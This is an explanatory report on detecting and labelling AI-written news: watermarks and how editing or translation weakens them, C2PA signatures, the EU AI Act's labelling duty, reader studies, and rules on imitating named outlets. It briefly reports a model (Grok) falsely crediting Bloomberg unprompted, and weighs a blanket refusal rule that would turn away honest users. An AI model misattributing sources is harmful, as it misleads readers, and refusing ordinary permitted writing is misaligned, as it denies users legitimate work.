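Improvements in the models may also weaken the mark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves the tournament fewer real alternatives. The high detection rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found for news-like text came from a small 2022 model that could continue each passage in any way. It doesn't show how well a detector would do on a tightly specified agency report from a 2026 model.

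### Edits, translations and unmarked models

Editing weakens a watermark because it replaces some of the words the model chose. OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a setting meant to flag no more than 1% of unmarked text, according to OpenAI figures reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. After a quarter of the words have changed, it catches only 17%.

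An ordinary newsroom edit could change that much. An editor might cut a model's draft, rewrite the lead and add a local quotation without meaning to hide anything. Someone who does want to hide a text's origin has a further advantage, because no watermark can withstand every determined attempt to remove it, according to *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026).

Translation can remove a watermark or add one. Translating a marked article replaces nearly all of its words, so the original watermark mostly disappears. But if Claude does the translating, the new version carries Claude's watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns press offices that a release drafted by a person could end up with an AI watermark if they use Claude to tidy or translate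 it.

The operators of the Iranian "Bogus Bylines" campaign had ChatGPT revise their drafts. If textGrain had existed at the time, some of their columns might have carried a watermark, but it would not have shown that the authors were invented.

Open-weight models are a larger gap because a developer can't force people who run a model on their own computers to keep the watermark on. The Dougan network already uses such models. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining watermarks with detectors that look for other signs of machine writing.

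### How a publisher signs an article

Publishers can work from the opposite direction and mark what is genuine. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, known as C2PA, which calls its signed records Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) publishes the technical specification. In simplified form, a newspaper would sign a photograph or an article as follows:

1. Its software writes a **claim**, a record that brings together statements about the file, such as when somebody made it and what edits followed.
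2. The record includes a **hash** of the content. If anyone changes "2.3 kilograms" to "3.2 kilograms", the hash of the new version no longer matches.
3. The software adds a digital **signature** to the claim, using a private key that only the newspaper holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
4. A **certificate** from an outside authority confirms that the public key belongs to the newspaper.

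C2PA's *Content Credentials*, an older version of the specification, lists the checks in order. Software first tests the signature and its time stamp. It then checks whether the authority has cancelled the certificate, for instance because somebody stole the private key. Finally, it checks the statements and compares the content with its hash.

A signature is much harder to imitate than a logo or a byline. The operators of foxnews.in could copy Fox News's page design and use Rebecca Rosenberg's name, but they could not have signed an article with Fox News's private key. They could, however, have obtained a certificate for their own company and used it to produce a valid signature. The reader therefore has to check who signed the article as well as whether the signature is valid.

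The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body, keeps a list of certificates it has confirmed belong to news publishers. The BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the New York Times and Microsoft started a group called Project Origin to develop ways of signing news, and C2PA consulted the group on its standard. In 2024 BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, began attaching credentials to some pictures and videos, with details of how it had checked them.

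A valid signature does not guarantee good reporting. Wired could have signed the invented Minecraft wedding feature by "Margaux Blanchard", and the signature would have passed every check because Wired did publish the article. One of Dougan's invented newspapers could also sign its own stories, and the signature would prove only that they came from that site.

### Credentials for plain text

C2PA designed its credentials mainly for files such as photographs and videos, which have room for extra data. Plain text has no such room, and C2PA's implementation guidance gives it as an example of a format that can't hold a credential. The guidance suggests keeping the record in a separate database.

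Newer versions of the standard offer other options. The software documentation *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three in version 2.4. A publisher can put the credential in a web page's code, in a comment block for file types that allow one, or in a string of invisible characters within the text. The invisible characters are meant to survive copying and pasting.

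However, a reader who copies only one paragraph may leave these signatures behind, and an app that removes unusual characters will delete them. Even if a signature survives, its hash covers the original text, so a copy with a sentence missing will fail the check. These methods are also recent. Anthropic, for example, attaches credentials to image files that Claude produces but relies on the watermark for text. Most articles in 2026 are unlikely to have a signature on their text.

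### One article, from newsroom to screenshot

Suppose a water main bursts and closes a school in Pindle Marsh. A reporter at the town's newspaper gives her notes to a chatbot that watermarks its text, and the chatbot writes a 300-word article. The newspaper signs the articles it publishes.

| What happens | Watermark | Content Credential |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot writes the article | Detectable | None yet |
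| An editor shortens it and corrects a quotation | Weaker | None yet |
| The newspaper signs and publishes it | No further change | Valid |
| Another site republishes it with a new first sentence | Slightly weaker | Fails the check, unless the site signs its own version |
| A reader pastes one paragraph into a message | Probably too short to detect | Probably lost |
| Another reader posts a screenshot of the whole article | Still present in the words | Lost |
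| Somebody alters the screenshot to say that every school in the county has closed | Still present | Nothing left to check |

A screenshot removes the credential because the phone creates a new picture file without copying the old data. The watermark can survive because it consists of the choice of words, which software can read from the picture and a detector can then test. Similarly, OpenAI uses both methods on its images because credentials provide more detail but watermarks last longer.

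The watermark survives in the altered screenshot, but it doesn't help the reader detect the change. Changing a few words hardly affects the watermark, so a detector would give almost the same result for the true article and the false one. The credential would have exposed the change, but it was lost one step earlier.

### What a mark or its absence tells a reader

| | If the check finds it | If the check finds nothing |
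|---|---|---|
| AI watermark | That company's model probably wrote, translated or heavily edited at least part of the text | A person may have written it, or an unmarked model, or the text may be too short or too heavily edited |
| Content Credential | The named signer signed exactly this content, and nobody has changed it since | The publisher may not sign its articles, or the credential may have been lost in copying |

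A credential can also be present but fail its check. This means something has changed since the publisher signed the content, but the change may be as innocent as a corrected spelling.

How much an editor should trust a watermark result depends on what share of the submissions are watermarked. Suppose she checks 1,000 submissions of about 200 tokens each, and 50 of them are unedited ChatGPT text with a watermark. At OpenAI's published rates, the detector would catch about 40 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 10 of the others, so four out of five flags would be correct. If only five submissions came from ChatGPT, the detector would catch about four of them and still wrongly flag about 10 others.

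At these rates, a missing watermark proves little. The detector finds no mark in about 99% of human-written passages and 20% of unedited ChatGPT passages, so a negative result is about five times as likely if a person wrote the passage. After a quarter of the words have changed, the detector misses 83% of ChatGPT passages, and a negative result is almost useless to the editor. It is even less useful for text from a model that has no watermark.

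Even a correctly detected watermark does not show that a story is false, and neither does the AI writing style that misled Su and colleagues' detectors. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a commentary from the United Nations University, argues that Claude's watermark is narrower than the coverage of it suggested.

A valid credential is more useful against outlet impersonation because it can confirm that a story came from the outlet named on it. A missing credential would help identify a fake only if the outlet signed everything it published and social media platforms kept the credentials intact. A fake Euronews video would then stand out because it had no credential, but at present many genuine clips also reach viewers without one.

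## The European duty to label AI-written news, and what labels do to readers

Only software can read the watermarks and signatures described so far. Since August 2026, the European Union has also required some publishers to put a visible label on AI-written text. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets the rules for both marks and labels. Whether a news article needs a label often depends more on whether a person checked it than on how much of it a model wrote.

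### One duty for AI companies, another for publishers

Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies and other bodies that offer AI systems in the EU under their own name. They must mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, in a form software can read. Article 50(4) applies to deployers, anyone who uses an AI system professionally. For news, the deployer is usually the publisher, which must disclose that AI generated or altered a text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

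The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the EU's executive interprets these duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. In the Commission's view, a text is published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, so a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user doesn't count. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health and the environment, at local as well as national level. One example is a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision.

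A story about a burst water main that closes a school would therefore qualify. An invented version probably would too, because the Commission asks whether a text is meant to communicate "knowledge, opinions or facts", and a fabricator presents the story as fact.

Readers must be able to see the label at the start of the text without a special tool. A publisher can't rely on the AI company's watermark or on a notice in its own terms of use.

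AI companies have more choice about how to mark text, but the European Commission also expects them to make detection available to people who may see the text. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their text detectors, which seems to fall short of that. The Commission adds that a mark should not involve information about who created the content, although outsiders can't check whether companies comply.

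Neither duty covers every use of AI. The table applies the European Commission's examples to a newspaper.

| What the newspaper uses AI for | Must the AI company mark the result? | Must the newspaper label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | No | Probably not |
| Translating a reporter's article | No | Yes, unless a person reviews the translation |
| Summarising an article or substantially rewriting it | Yes | Yes, unless a person reviews the text |
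| Writing an article from a reporter's notes | Yes | Yes, unless a person reviews the text |
| Making a realistic but false picture of a politician | Yes | Yes, even if an editor approves it |

Companies may mark more than the law requires, as Anthropic does with Claude's translations.

### When a publisher can leave out the label

A publisher doesn't have to label AI text if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

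The European Commission interprets the first condition strictly. A reviewer has to know the subject, examine the substance of the text and check its facts. An editor must have the authority to change or reject the text for reasons of substance, and must actually engage with it. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy or asking a second AI system to review the first one's work isn't enough. If an AI tool makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the article, the exception no longer applies.

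Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The publisher should make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds this responsibility. Most newspapers already do this on their websites or in print.

The exception makes some sense because a fact-check is more useful than knowing which software wrote a story to a reader who wants to know whether the story is true. But the reader can't see whether anyone checked it. MJRC (2026), a journalism research centre, has planned a study of how European news organisations apply the rule, which will compare what newsrooms say about their editorial arrangements with what the public can see of them.

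### What is in force in December 2026

Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU had just amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It published this law on 24 July, and the law came into force three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an article by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The amendment gave AI companies more time to mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. This grace period ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so the marking duty now covers older systems too. Publishers got no extension and have had to label AI-written text since 2 August, including text generated before that date but not yet published. Articles published before 2 August don't need a label.

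The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 EU languages, all except Romanian. Publishers have to comply with the labelling duty in either case, because it comes from the Act itself.

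Six independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice, and the final version dates from 10 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signing is voluntary and adds no legal duties. The code has one section on marking for AI companies and another on labelling for publishers and other users, with an optional EU icon. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the code adequate. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while others have to show that their own methods are good enough.

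AI companies that sign the code of practice agree to combine watermarks with digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The news standards body IPTC quotes another commitment to keep existing metadata marks where technically feasible when an AI system transforms someone else's content. This could help preserve a newspaper's signature on a photograph, but most plain text has no metadata to keep.

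By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one section, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section on marking. The developers of Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which VEX-Bench tested, are not on the list, but they have the same legal duties if they offer those systems in the EU.

The 219 signatories of the labelling section include the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min and the Greek site Dimokratia. Reuters, Le Monde and Euronews are not on the list, but that doesn't mean they are breaking the law. They may have seen little reason to sign if their editors review everything they publish.

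### A newspaper that uses AI drafts

Suppose the newspaper in Pindle Marsh is in the EU, and a reporter has a chatbot draft an article from her notes about the burst water main. The newspaper can publish the article without a label if an editor checks the draft against the notes, calls the water company and approves it, but needs to label it if the editor only corrects the punctuation.

Mistakes are more likely with smaller website features. A tool that automatically adds a three-sentence summary to each article produces new AI text after the editor has finished. The newspaper would have to label the summary or have someone check it, even if a reporter wrote the whole article.

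Freelance work is harder to classify. The European Commission treats a newspaper as the deployer when freelancers use AI on its behalf and under its control. But a publisher isn't a deployer if it only distributes other people's AI content and has no authority over how they made it. A magazine deceived by a fake freelancer like "Margaux Blanchard" could argue that it was only a distributor, in which case the duty to disclose would fall on the fraudster.

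### An AI content site with no editor

The European Commission lists a website that publishes AI articles on EU policy without human review as an example of a publisher that must use labels. The owner could avoid the labels by hiring an editor, but proper checking would use up much of the money saved by using AI. DCWeekly published about 94 articles a day in 2023, and checking that many at 15 minutes each would take more than 23 hours of work every day.

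A national authority can fine a publisher up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a site with a turnover of €2 million would face a maximum of €60,000. Anyone can complain to the authority. It has to show that AI wrote the article and that the publisher neither labelled it nor qualified for the exception, but it doesn't have to prove that the article is false.

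Proving that AI wrote the text could be difficult if the operator denies it. A watermark would help if the text still had one. The operator would also have to explain who reviewed thousands of articles.

### A covert foreign operation

Article 50 formally covers an operation like the Dougan network. The European Commission applies the labelling duty to publishers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will read the content. A site that poses as a German newspaper before a German election clearly meets that test. The exception requires a genuine review and somebody legally responsible, so an invented editor couldn't satisfy it.

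The duty is hard to enforce. A site that hides its owners won't label its articles, and an authority in Berlin has little chance of collecting a fine in Moscow.

The marking duty also leaves this gap open. The European Commission applies it to open-source AI systems but not to a model released separately as a component for others to build on. Someone who alters a model and puts it into service can become a provider, who must mark the output. If the network's operators run an altered Llama 3 on their own server, they would probably have to mark its text themselves.

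The law also does not cover much of the distribution. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no labelling duty, and neither do influencers who only share a fabricated story, because they do not count as deployers of the AI system. Yet the network's most successful stories reached most of their audience through influencers.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does apply to the largest platforms. The European Commission explains that these platforms must assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and that the law mentions prominent markings on realistic but false images, audio and video. The provision on markings covers fakes made with any tool, whereas Article 50 covers only those made with AI. It doesn't extend to text, so it suits the fake Euronews videos better than Dougan's articles.

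### What Swiss readers did when they learned about the AI

Laws like Article 50 are based on the assumption that readers can use the information in a label. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment on how readers respond to this information. In May 2024 they recruited 599 adults in German-speaking Switzerland and randomly assigned them to three groups.

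The first group read articles on Swiss politics by journalists at SRF, the public broadcaster. The second read versions that ChatGPT had rewritten without dropping any information. The third read short articles that ChatGPT had written in the broadcaster's style from only the headline and introduction of each original. Everyone read two excerpts of up to 150 words and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers then told participants how the articles had been made and asked about their willingness to read.

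| Average rating | Journalist | Rewritten by AI | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the disclosure* | | | |
| Credibility | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Expertise | 3.56 | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| Readability | 3.15 | 3.14 | 3.19 |
| *After the disclosure* | | | |
| Willing to continue reading the article | 2.48 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| Willing to read AI-generated news in future | 2.37 | 2.34 | 2.46 |

None of the differences before the disclosure was statistically significant. For credibility, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between AI-written and human-written articles runs from about −0.13 to 0.11, so a large difference is unlikely. For the third group, ChatGPT had not seen the body of the original article, so any further details came from its training data or were invented. Readers still found them as credible as SRF's reporting. The study did not measure whether those details were accurate.

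The disclosure made people more interested in the AI articles. Gilardi and colleagues had predicted less interest in the rewritten articles, and their paper is inconsistent about what they predicted for the fully AI-written ones. They suggest that readers were curious. Some may have wanted another look at a text that had seemed human. The disclosure didn't have the same effect on interest in AI news in general, and willingness to read it stayed below the middle of the scale in all three groups.

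The experiment provides little evidence about how a label affects belief, because participants rated credibility before they learned about the AI. It also compared people who were told that AI was involved with people who were told that a journalist wrote the article, with no group that was told nothing about authorship. The researchers asked participants whether they would continue reading but didn't observe whether they did.

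### Labels that readers see first

A label under Article 50 appears before the text, so experiments that show readers the label first are more relevant. Gilardi and colleagues review several. In 2024 Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that readers trusted news less when it carried an AI label, even when they didn't judge the article less accurate or fair. The effect was strongest among people who generally trusted the news. Listing an article's sources offset some of the loss of trust.

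In the same year Sacha Altay and Gilardi found that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Readers tended to assume that AI had done all the work. Steve Bien-Aimé and colleagues reported in 2025 that readers misunderstood bylines in a similar way. A strictly accurate label can therefore mislead readers about an article in which AI rewrote only two paragraphs.

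However, the picture labels that Adena and colleagues tested hardly affected demand for a newsletter, perhaps because a caption is easy to overlook. The experiments on text instead stated the AI's role in the headline or byline.

*Believing Journalists, AI, or Fake News*, a 2022 study by Kolo, Mütterlein and Schmid, examined the role of trust in the media. During a COVID-19 lockdown, 263 people in Germany each read one of three texts about the disease: an article from the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a false message that had circulated on WhatsApp, or an AI-generated newsletter from a public broadcaster. Half the versions had a byline saying that AI had generated the text, whether or not this was true.

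Readers with high trust in the media rated the readability of texts with the AI byline at 3.38 on average, compared with 3.75 for texts without it. Their credibility ratings did not differ significantly. Among readers with low trust, the byline made no significant difference to any rating. Kolo and colleagues conclude that these readers are less averse to AI text.

That conclusion is weak because only 63 participants had low trust. Even if the byline had lowered their readability scores by as much, a group that small would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing a significant effect. The sample was also limited to students and people they knew.

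Kolo and colleagues combined all three texts when they analysed the AI byline, so their results don't show whether it made readers more suspicious of the false WhatsApp message than of the newspaper article. The study could have tested whether an AI label protects readers from false news, since some people saw the message with the byline and others without it.

### Honest publishers pay and deceivers don't

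Critics of labelling can point out that publishers who follow the law may lose their readers' trust, while propagandists can avoid this by ignoring the law. If Toff and Simon's finding holds more widely, the loss of trust would be greatest among the readers serious newspapers most depend on.

The editorial exception removes much of this burden, because a newspaper that checks its AI drafts doesn't have to label them. It still has to pay for the checking, but a responsible newspaper would check them anyway. The remaining burden falls mainly on publishers that don't want to pay for an editor, and it seems reasonable for them to tell readers so.

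Because of the exception, publishers who follow the rules will usually label only articles that nobody has properly reviewed. The label "No editor has checked this text" would be more useful to readers than "AI-generated", and it wouldn't penalise publishers merely for using the technology.

Supporters can also reply that a rule may be worth having even if the worst offenders ignore it. Article 50 gives authorities a reason to act against an anonymous content site inside the EU without having to argue about whether its articles are true, much as trademark law helped American prosecutors act against Doppelganger's copied websites. This reply doesn't answer the objection for covert operations abroad, against which investigators, platforms and AI companies that monitor accounts on their own services are likely to achieve more than a labelling duty.

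### What a missing label suggests

Labels could also make unlabelled falsehoods more believable. Once readers are used to seeing AI labels, they may assume a journalist wrote any article that doesn't have one.

Such an inference would be a mistake even if every legitimate publisher obeyed the law. Imagine 1,000 news articles, of which:

- reporters wrote 900
- AI wrote 70 that an editor then reviewed
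- AI wrote 20 that nobody reviewed
- AI wrote 10 fabricated stories for a covert operation

Only the 20 unreviewed articles carry labels. Of the other 980, AI wrote 80, or about 8%. Fabricated stories make up 1% of all 1,000 articles and about 1% of the unlabelled ones. Readers therefore learn almost nothing about whether a story is true from the lack of a label, but a reader who thinks the law requires a label on all AI text could easily take a missing label as evidence that the story is true.

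One reply is that most readers already assume a person wrote the news, so a missing label may add little to their trust. The Swiss participants, who saw no labels, rated the AI articles as highly as the human ones. Labels might even make people more suspicious of all news, as the warning video did in the experiment by Tulin and colleagues.

None of these experiments measured which effect is stronger. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same mixture of news, with labels on some of the AI articles for only one group. If that group believed the unlabelled fabrications more often than the other group believed the same articles, the labels would be helping the fabricators. Researchers would also need to compare how often each group believed the true stories, because the labels might make readers more trusting or more suspicious of everything unlabelled.

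## Whether a model should write in the style of a named outlet

AI companies have to decide which requests their models should decline. A request for a story "in the style of Reuters" is hard to judge because it could come from a student, a press officer or someone trying to start a bank run. The companies' published rules forbid impersonation but leave style largely to the user. People who want stricter or looser rules disagree mainly about whether the harm comes from the style, the name on the story or the story itself.

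### What the companies' rules cover

AI companies publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and the company can close the accounts of people who break it. A document such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants the model to behave, and the company trains the model to follow it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and attempts to infringe intellectual property. They make no exception for parody, but the ban on impersonation is part of a wider rule against manipulating or deceiving people, so a parody that deceives nobody probably doesn't break it. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* sets extra rules for ChatGPT agent, which acts on websites for its user. These forbid impersonating an organisation "without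 consent or legal right", so a newspaper could use its own name.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from impersonating a real media outlet, or creating a fake one, to mislead people about where something came from. Its section on elections also forbids content that falsely appears to come from a news outlet. The policy exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from one of its bans on impersonation. A neighbouring ban on misleading information about events has no such exemption, but a story that a teacher has clearly labelled as invented would be unlikely to mislead anyone.

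Anthropic already had most of these rules, but they were spread across several sections. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company brought them together after catching state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fabricated news sites. The new version took effect on 12 November.

The same revision relaxed the rules for honest publishers. For uses it lists as high-risk, such as medical advice and hiring, Anthropic requires that a qualified person review the model's recommendation and that the people affected be told AI was involved. Southern (2026) reports in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* that automated publishing is no longer on the list. Rijo (2026) describes the change in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* as the removal of journalism. A newspaper in the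 European Union must still follow the labelling law.

Neither company's usage policy contains a rule on house style. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) leaves style mostly to the user. It assigns instructions to five levels of authority, from root rules that nobody can override to guidelines that a user can override by implication. In OpenAI's example, a user's request for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Under the spec, the model should follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories of harm. By that reasoning, a request for a news agency's style is an ordinary instruction, and only the story's content or a false claim about its source could justify a refusal.

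OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes following relevant professional norms. Both would weigh against writing a false agency report in any style. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI also deleted most of its detailed style guidance so that style would depend more on users' preferences.

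In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the red lines and the order of authority essentially unchanged between the two versions. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A request to write in a named outlet's style can easily be a difficult case, since faithfulness to the user and harm minimisation conflict when the model can't tell who is asking. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

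Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, it asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the response that would be best across the whole group. It also requires honesty in Claude's sincere statements, but not in fiction or persuasive writing that a user has requested. A news story invented at a user's request is therefore not a lie by Claude, though it may still be harmful.

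The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids impersonating an individual without disclosure in order to deceive. That rule doesn't mention organisations, so a fake Reuters report would have to come under a broader ban on deceptive actions. Google allows exceptions for educational and artistic purposes.

Meta's terms for Llama 3, the open-weight model that the Dougan network probably altered, forbid disinformation and impersonating another individual without consent. Meta can end the licence of someone who breaks these terms only if it learns of the violation.

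### What copyright and trademark law protect

American copyright law protects an author's wording but not facts, ideas or methods, so anyone may report a fact that the New York Times uncovered or put the outcome in a story's first sentence. House style consists largely of such methods. The AP Stylebook is copyrighted, but a writer who follows its rules for job titles isn't copying its text.

An imitation is more likely to infringe copyright if it copies an outlet's sentences. In *Infopaq*, a 2009 case about a Danish company that scanned newspapers for its clients, the EU's Court of Justice held that even an eleven-word extract could be protected if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation.

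Trademark law protects the signs that tell customers who made something, such as a newspaper's name and logo and perhaps a distinctive page design. American courts usually ask whether people are likely to be confused about who produced or approved something, which is why prosecutors could use trademark law against Doppelganger's look-alike web addresses. Using a name to describe something is generally allowed, so a teacher can call a text "an exercise in Reuters style". But a dateline containing "(Reuters)" names Reuters as the source.

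Parody has some legal protection. In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered a dog toy that looked like a whiskey bottle. It denied the toy's maker special free-speech protection because the company was using the joke as its own brand, but it accepted that a parody may be less likely to confuse people. A satirical article about the Times is therefore legally safer than a satirical site that trades under a very similar name.

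The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Most of the case is about copyright, but it includes a claim of trademark dilution. Dilution law protects famous marks against uses that damage their reputation, even if nobody is confused. The Times objects that the companies' models credited it with things it had never published. In one example from the complaint, a GPT model invented a Times article from January 2020 about a possible link between orange juice and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

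OpenAI and Microsoft did not challenge the Times's dilution claim in their early motions to dismiss parts of the case. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed similar claims by the New York Daily News and seven other newspapers to continue, without deciding whether the newspapers were right.

If the Times won its trademark dilution claim, AI companies would have a strong reason to stop their models from putting outlets' names on invented reports, but much less reason to stop them from imitating the Times's prose. The complaint also objects that the models mimic the paper's style, but copyright law gives more support to its objections to word-for-word copying and close summaries.

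### Declining to imitate any named outlet

A model could follow a rule against writing in a named outlet's style without knowing whether a story is true or what the user wants it for, because the outlet's name is usually in the request. Honest users would lose less than they might expect, because the model could still write in an ordinary news style, and few readers would notice whether a press release followed AP's rules for abbreviations. The rule would also keep the model from accidentally crediting a news agency when imitating its wire copy.

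A rule against imitating named outlets would still let a fabricator ask for ordinary news prose. No experiment has shown that a particular house style makes a false story more believable, so the rule would withhold what is probably the least important part of the imitation. It would also turn away freelancers who have to follow a magazine's guidelines, trainees at a news agency and the outlet's own staff.

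Supporters can reply that outlets have their own interests. A newspaper may spend decades developing a recognisable voice, and its owners might reasonably object when a company sells imitations of it to anyone who asks. The Times's complaint about mimicry comes closest to this argument in the lawsuit. But the argument is about fair competition and does little to help readers avoid fake news.

### Allowing the style but not a false claim of origin

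Anthropic's usage policy is closest to this position, because its impersonation rules depend on whether the user is misleading people about where a text came from. The distinction roughly matches the one between copyright and trademark.

An outlet's name can make people believe a report even when the style is wrong. In April 2013, hackers took over AP's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell more than 100 points within minutes and recovered once people learned the report was false. Journalists pointed out that the post did not follow AP style, but investors and trading software had reacted anyway because it came from AP's real account.

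The rule would prevent some accidental impersonation, such as Grok's unrequested credit to Bloomberg in VEX-Bench, but it wouldn't stop a user from typing "Reuters" at the top of an uncredited report. Honest writers would lose almost nothing, because they have no use for a false credit. A press officer, for example, needs her own employer's name on a release.

A false story that names no real outlet is a more serious problem. Most of Dougan's sites published articles under the names of invented newspapers, and a rule that protected only real outlets would allow those articles. Anthropic's policy covers them because it also bans fake outlets and misleading information, but those bans go beyond who a text claims to come from.

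The rule also has to allow text that truthfully names an outlet as its source. A newspaper that builds a writing tool on a company's model can state in the tool's instructions that the model is working for that newspaper. OpenAI ranks such developer instructions above those of an individual user. Someone making fake news could make the same statement, so a model provider that wanted to be sure would have to confirm the customer's identity outside the conversation.

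### Judging the content and its likely use

A report that a solvent bank has failed could do great damage in any style and under any name, so supporters of this position want the model to consider what the story says and what people are likely to do with it. Anthropic's constitution comes closest to this position because it asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best response overall, and that choice depends heavily on what the message says.

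Most people who ask for a story about a burst water main probably have a real announcement or a harmless exercise in mind, and a false version would usually cause limited trouble. Far fewer people have an honest reason to ask for a report that a named bank has collapsed. A bank's crisis team might want one for a drill, but an invented bank would work just as well. The harm could also be large and fast. On 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank after it had announced heavy losses. That news was true, but depositors who believed a false report could act just as quickly.

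A model often can't find out whether a story is true, as Khan and colleagues' test of a search-based system showed. OpenAI has a broader objection to leaving such decisions to a model. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

That objection is strong against a model that declines political commentary it considers harmful. It is weaker here, because whether a bank has failed is a question of fact, and OpenAI already makes exceptions for specific kinds of harm. The model can also require more evidence when more is at stake. Regulators normally announce bank failures promptly, unlike burst pipes, so the model can look for an announcement.

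Accuracy isn't a sufficient test, because a true report falsely credited to Reuters still misleads readers about who checked it. If the report later turns out to contain a mistake, readers will blame Reuters.

### Writing freely and relying on marks and monitoring

OpenAI has moved partway towards this position, according to the change log in its usage policies. In February 2021 the company clarified that it did not permit Tweet and Instagram generators, a rule about the kind of text rather than its content. In October 2022 it adopted what it called an outcomes-based approach. The following month it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would instead use software and people to monitor for violations. But OpenAI still forbids deception and wants its models to refuse some requests, so it doesn't fully hold the position.

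The main argument for going further is that investigators have much more information than the model does. The requests behind the "Bogus Bylines" columns looked unusual only when the accounts were viewed as a whole. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in scams, where the operators used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. Refusing such requests would also turn away many honest people.

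However, monitoring would come too late for the bank report, because depositors might already have moved their money by the time an investigator noticed the account. A watermark wouldn't prevent those withdrawals either.

Supporters can point out that monitoring can be fast. Anthropic uses what it calls real-time safeguards, which can block some outputs immediately. Blocking a false bank report before the user receives it would solve the timing problem, but the company would no longer be letting the model write freely, because a filter would be judging the content instead of the model.

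### Five requests under the four rules

To compare the rules, suppose a model receives these five requests:

- **Press release.** A water company's press officer wants a true announcement about a burst main written like an AP story.
- **Class exercise.** A journalism teacher wants a story in Reuters style about an invented event in an invented town, so that students can look for claims they could check.
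- **Parody.** A comedy writer wants the bronze goose story written as a New York Times front-page article, for a site that clearly presents itself as satire.
- **Own house style.** A newspaper wants a first draft from its reporter's notes, following its own stylebook.
- **Bank failure.** A user wants a report, credited to Reuters, that a real bank has collapsed. The bank is open and no regulator has announced anything.

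The table shows what a model would do if it followed each rule strictly and did nothing else.

| Request | Decline all imitation | Allow style, decline false origin | Judge content and likely use | Write freely and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Declines | Writes it under the water company's name | Writes it | Writes it |
| Class exercise | Declines | Writes it with an invented agency's name | Writes it | Writes it |
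| Parody | Declines | Writes it, with a clear notice that it is satire | Writes it | Writes it |
| Own house style | Declines, unless the rule has an exception for consent | Writes it under the newspaper's name | Writes it | Writes it |
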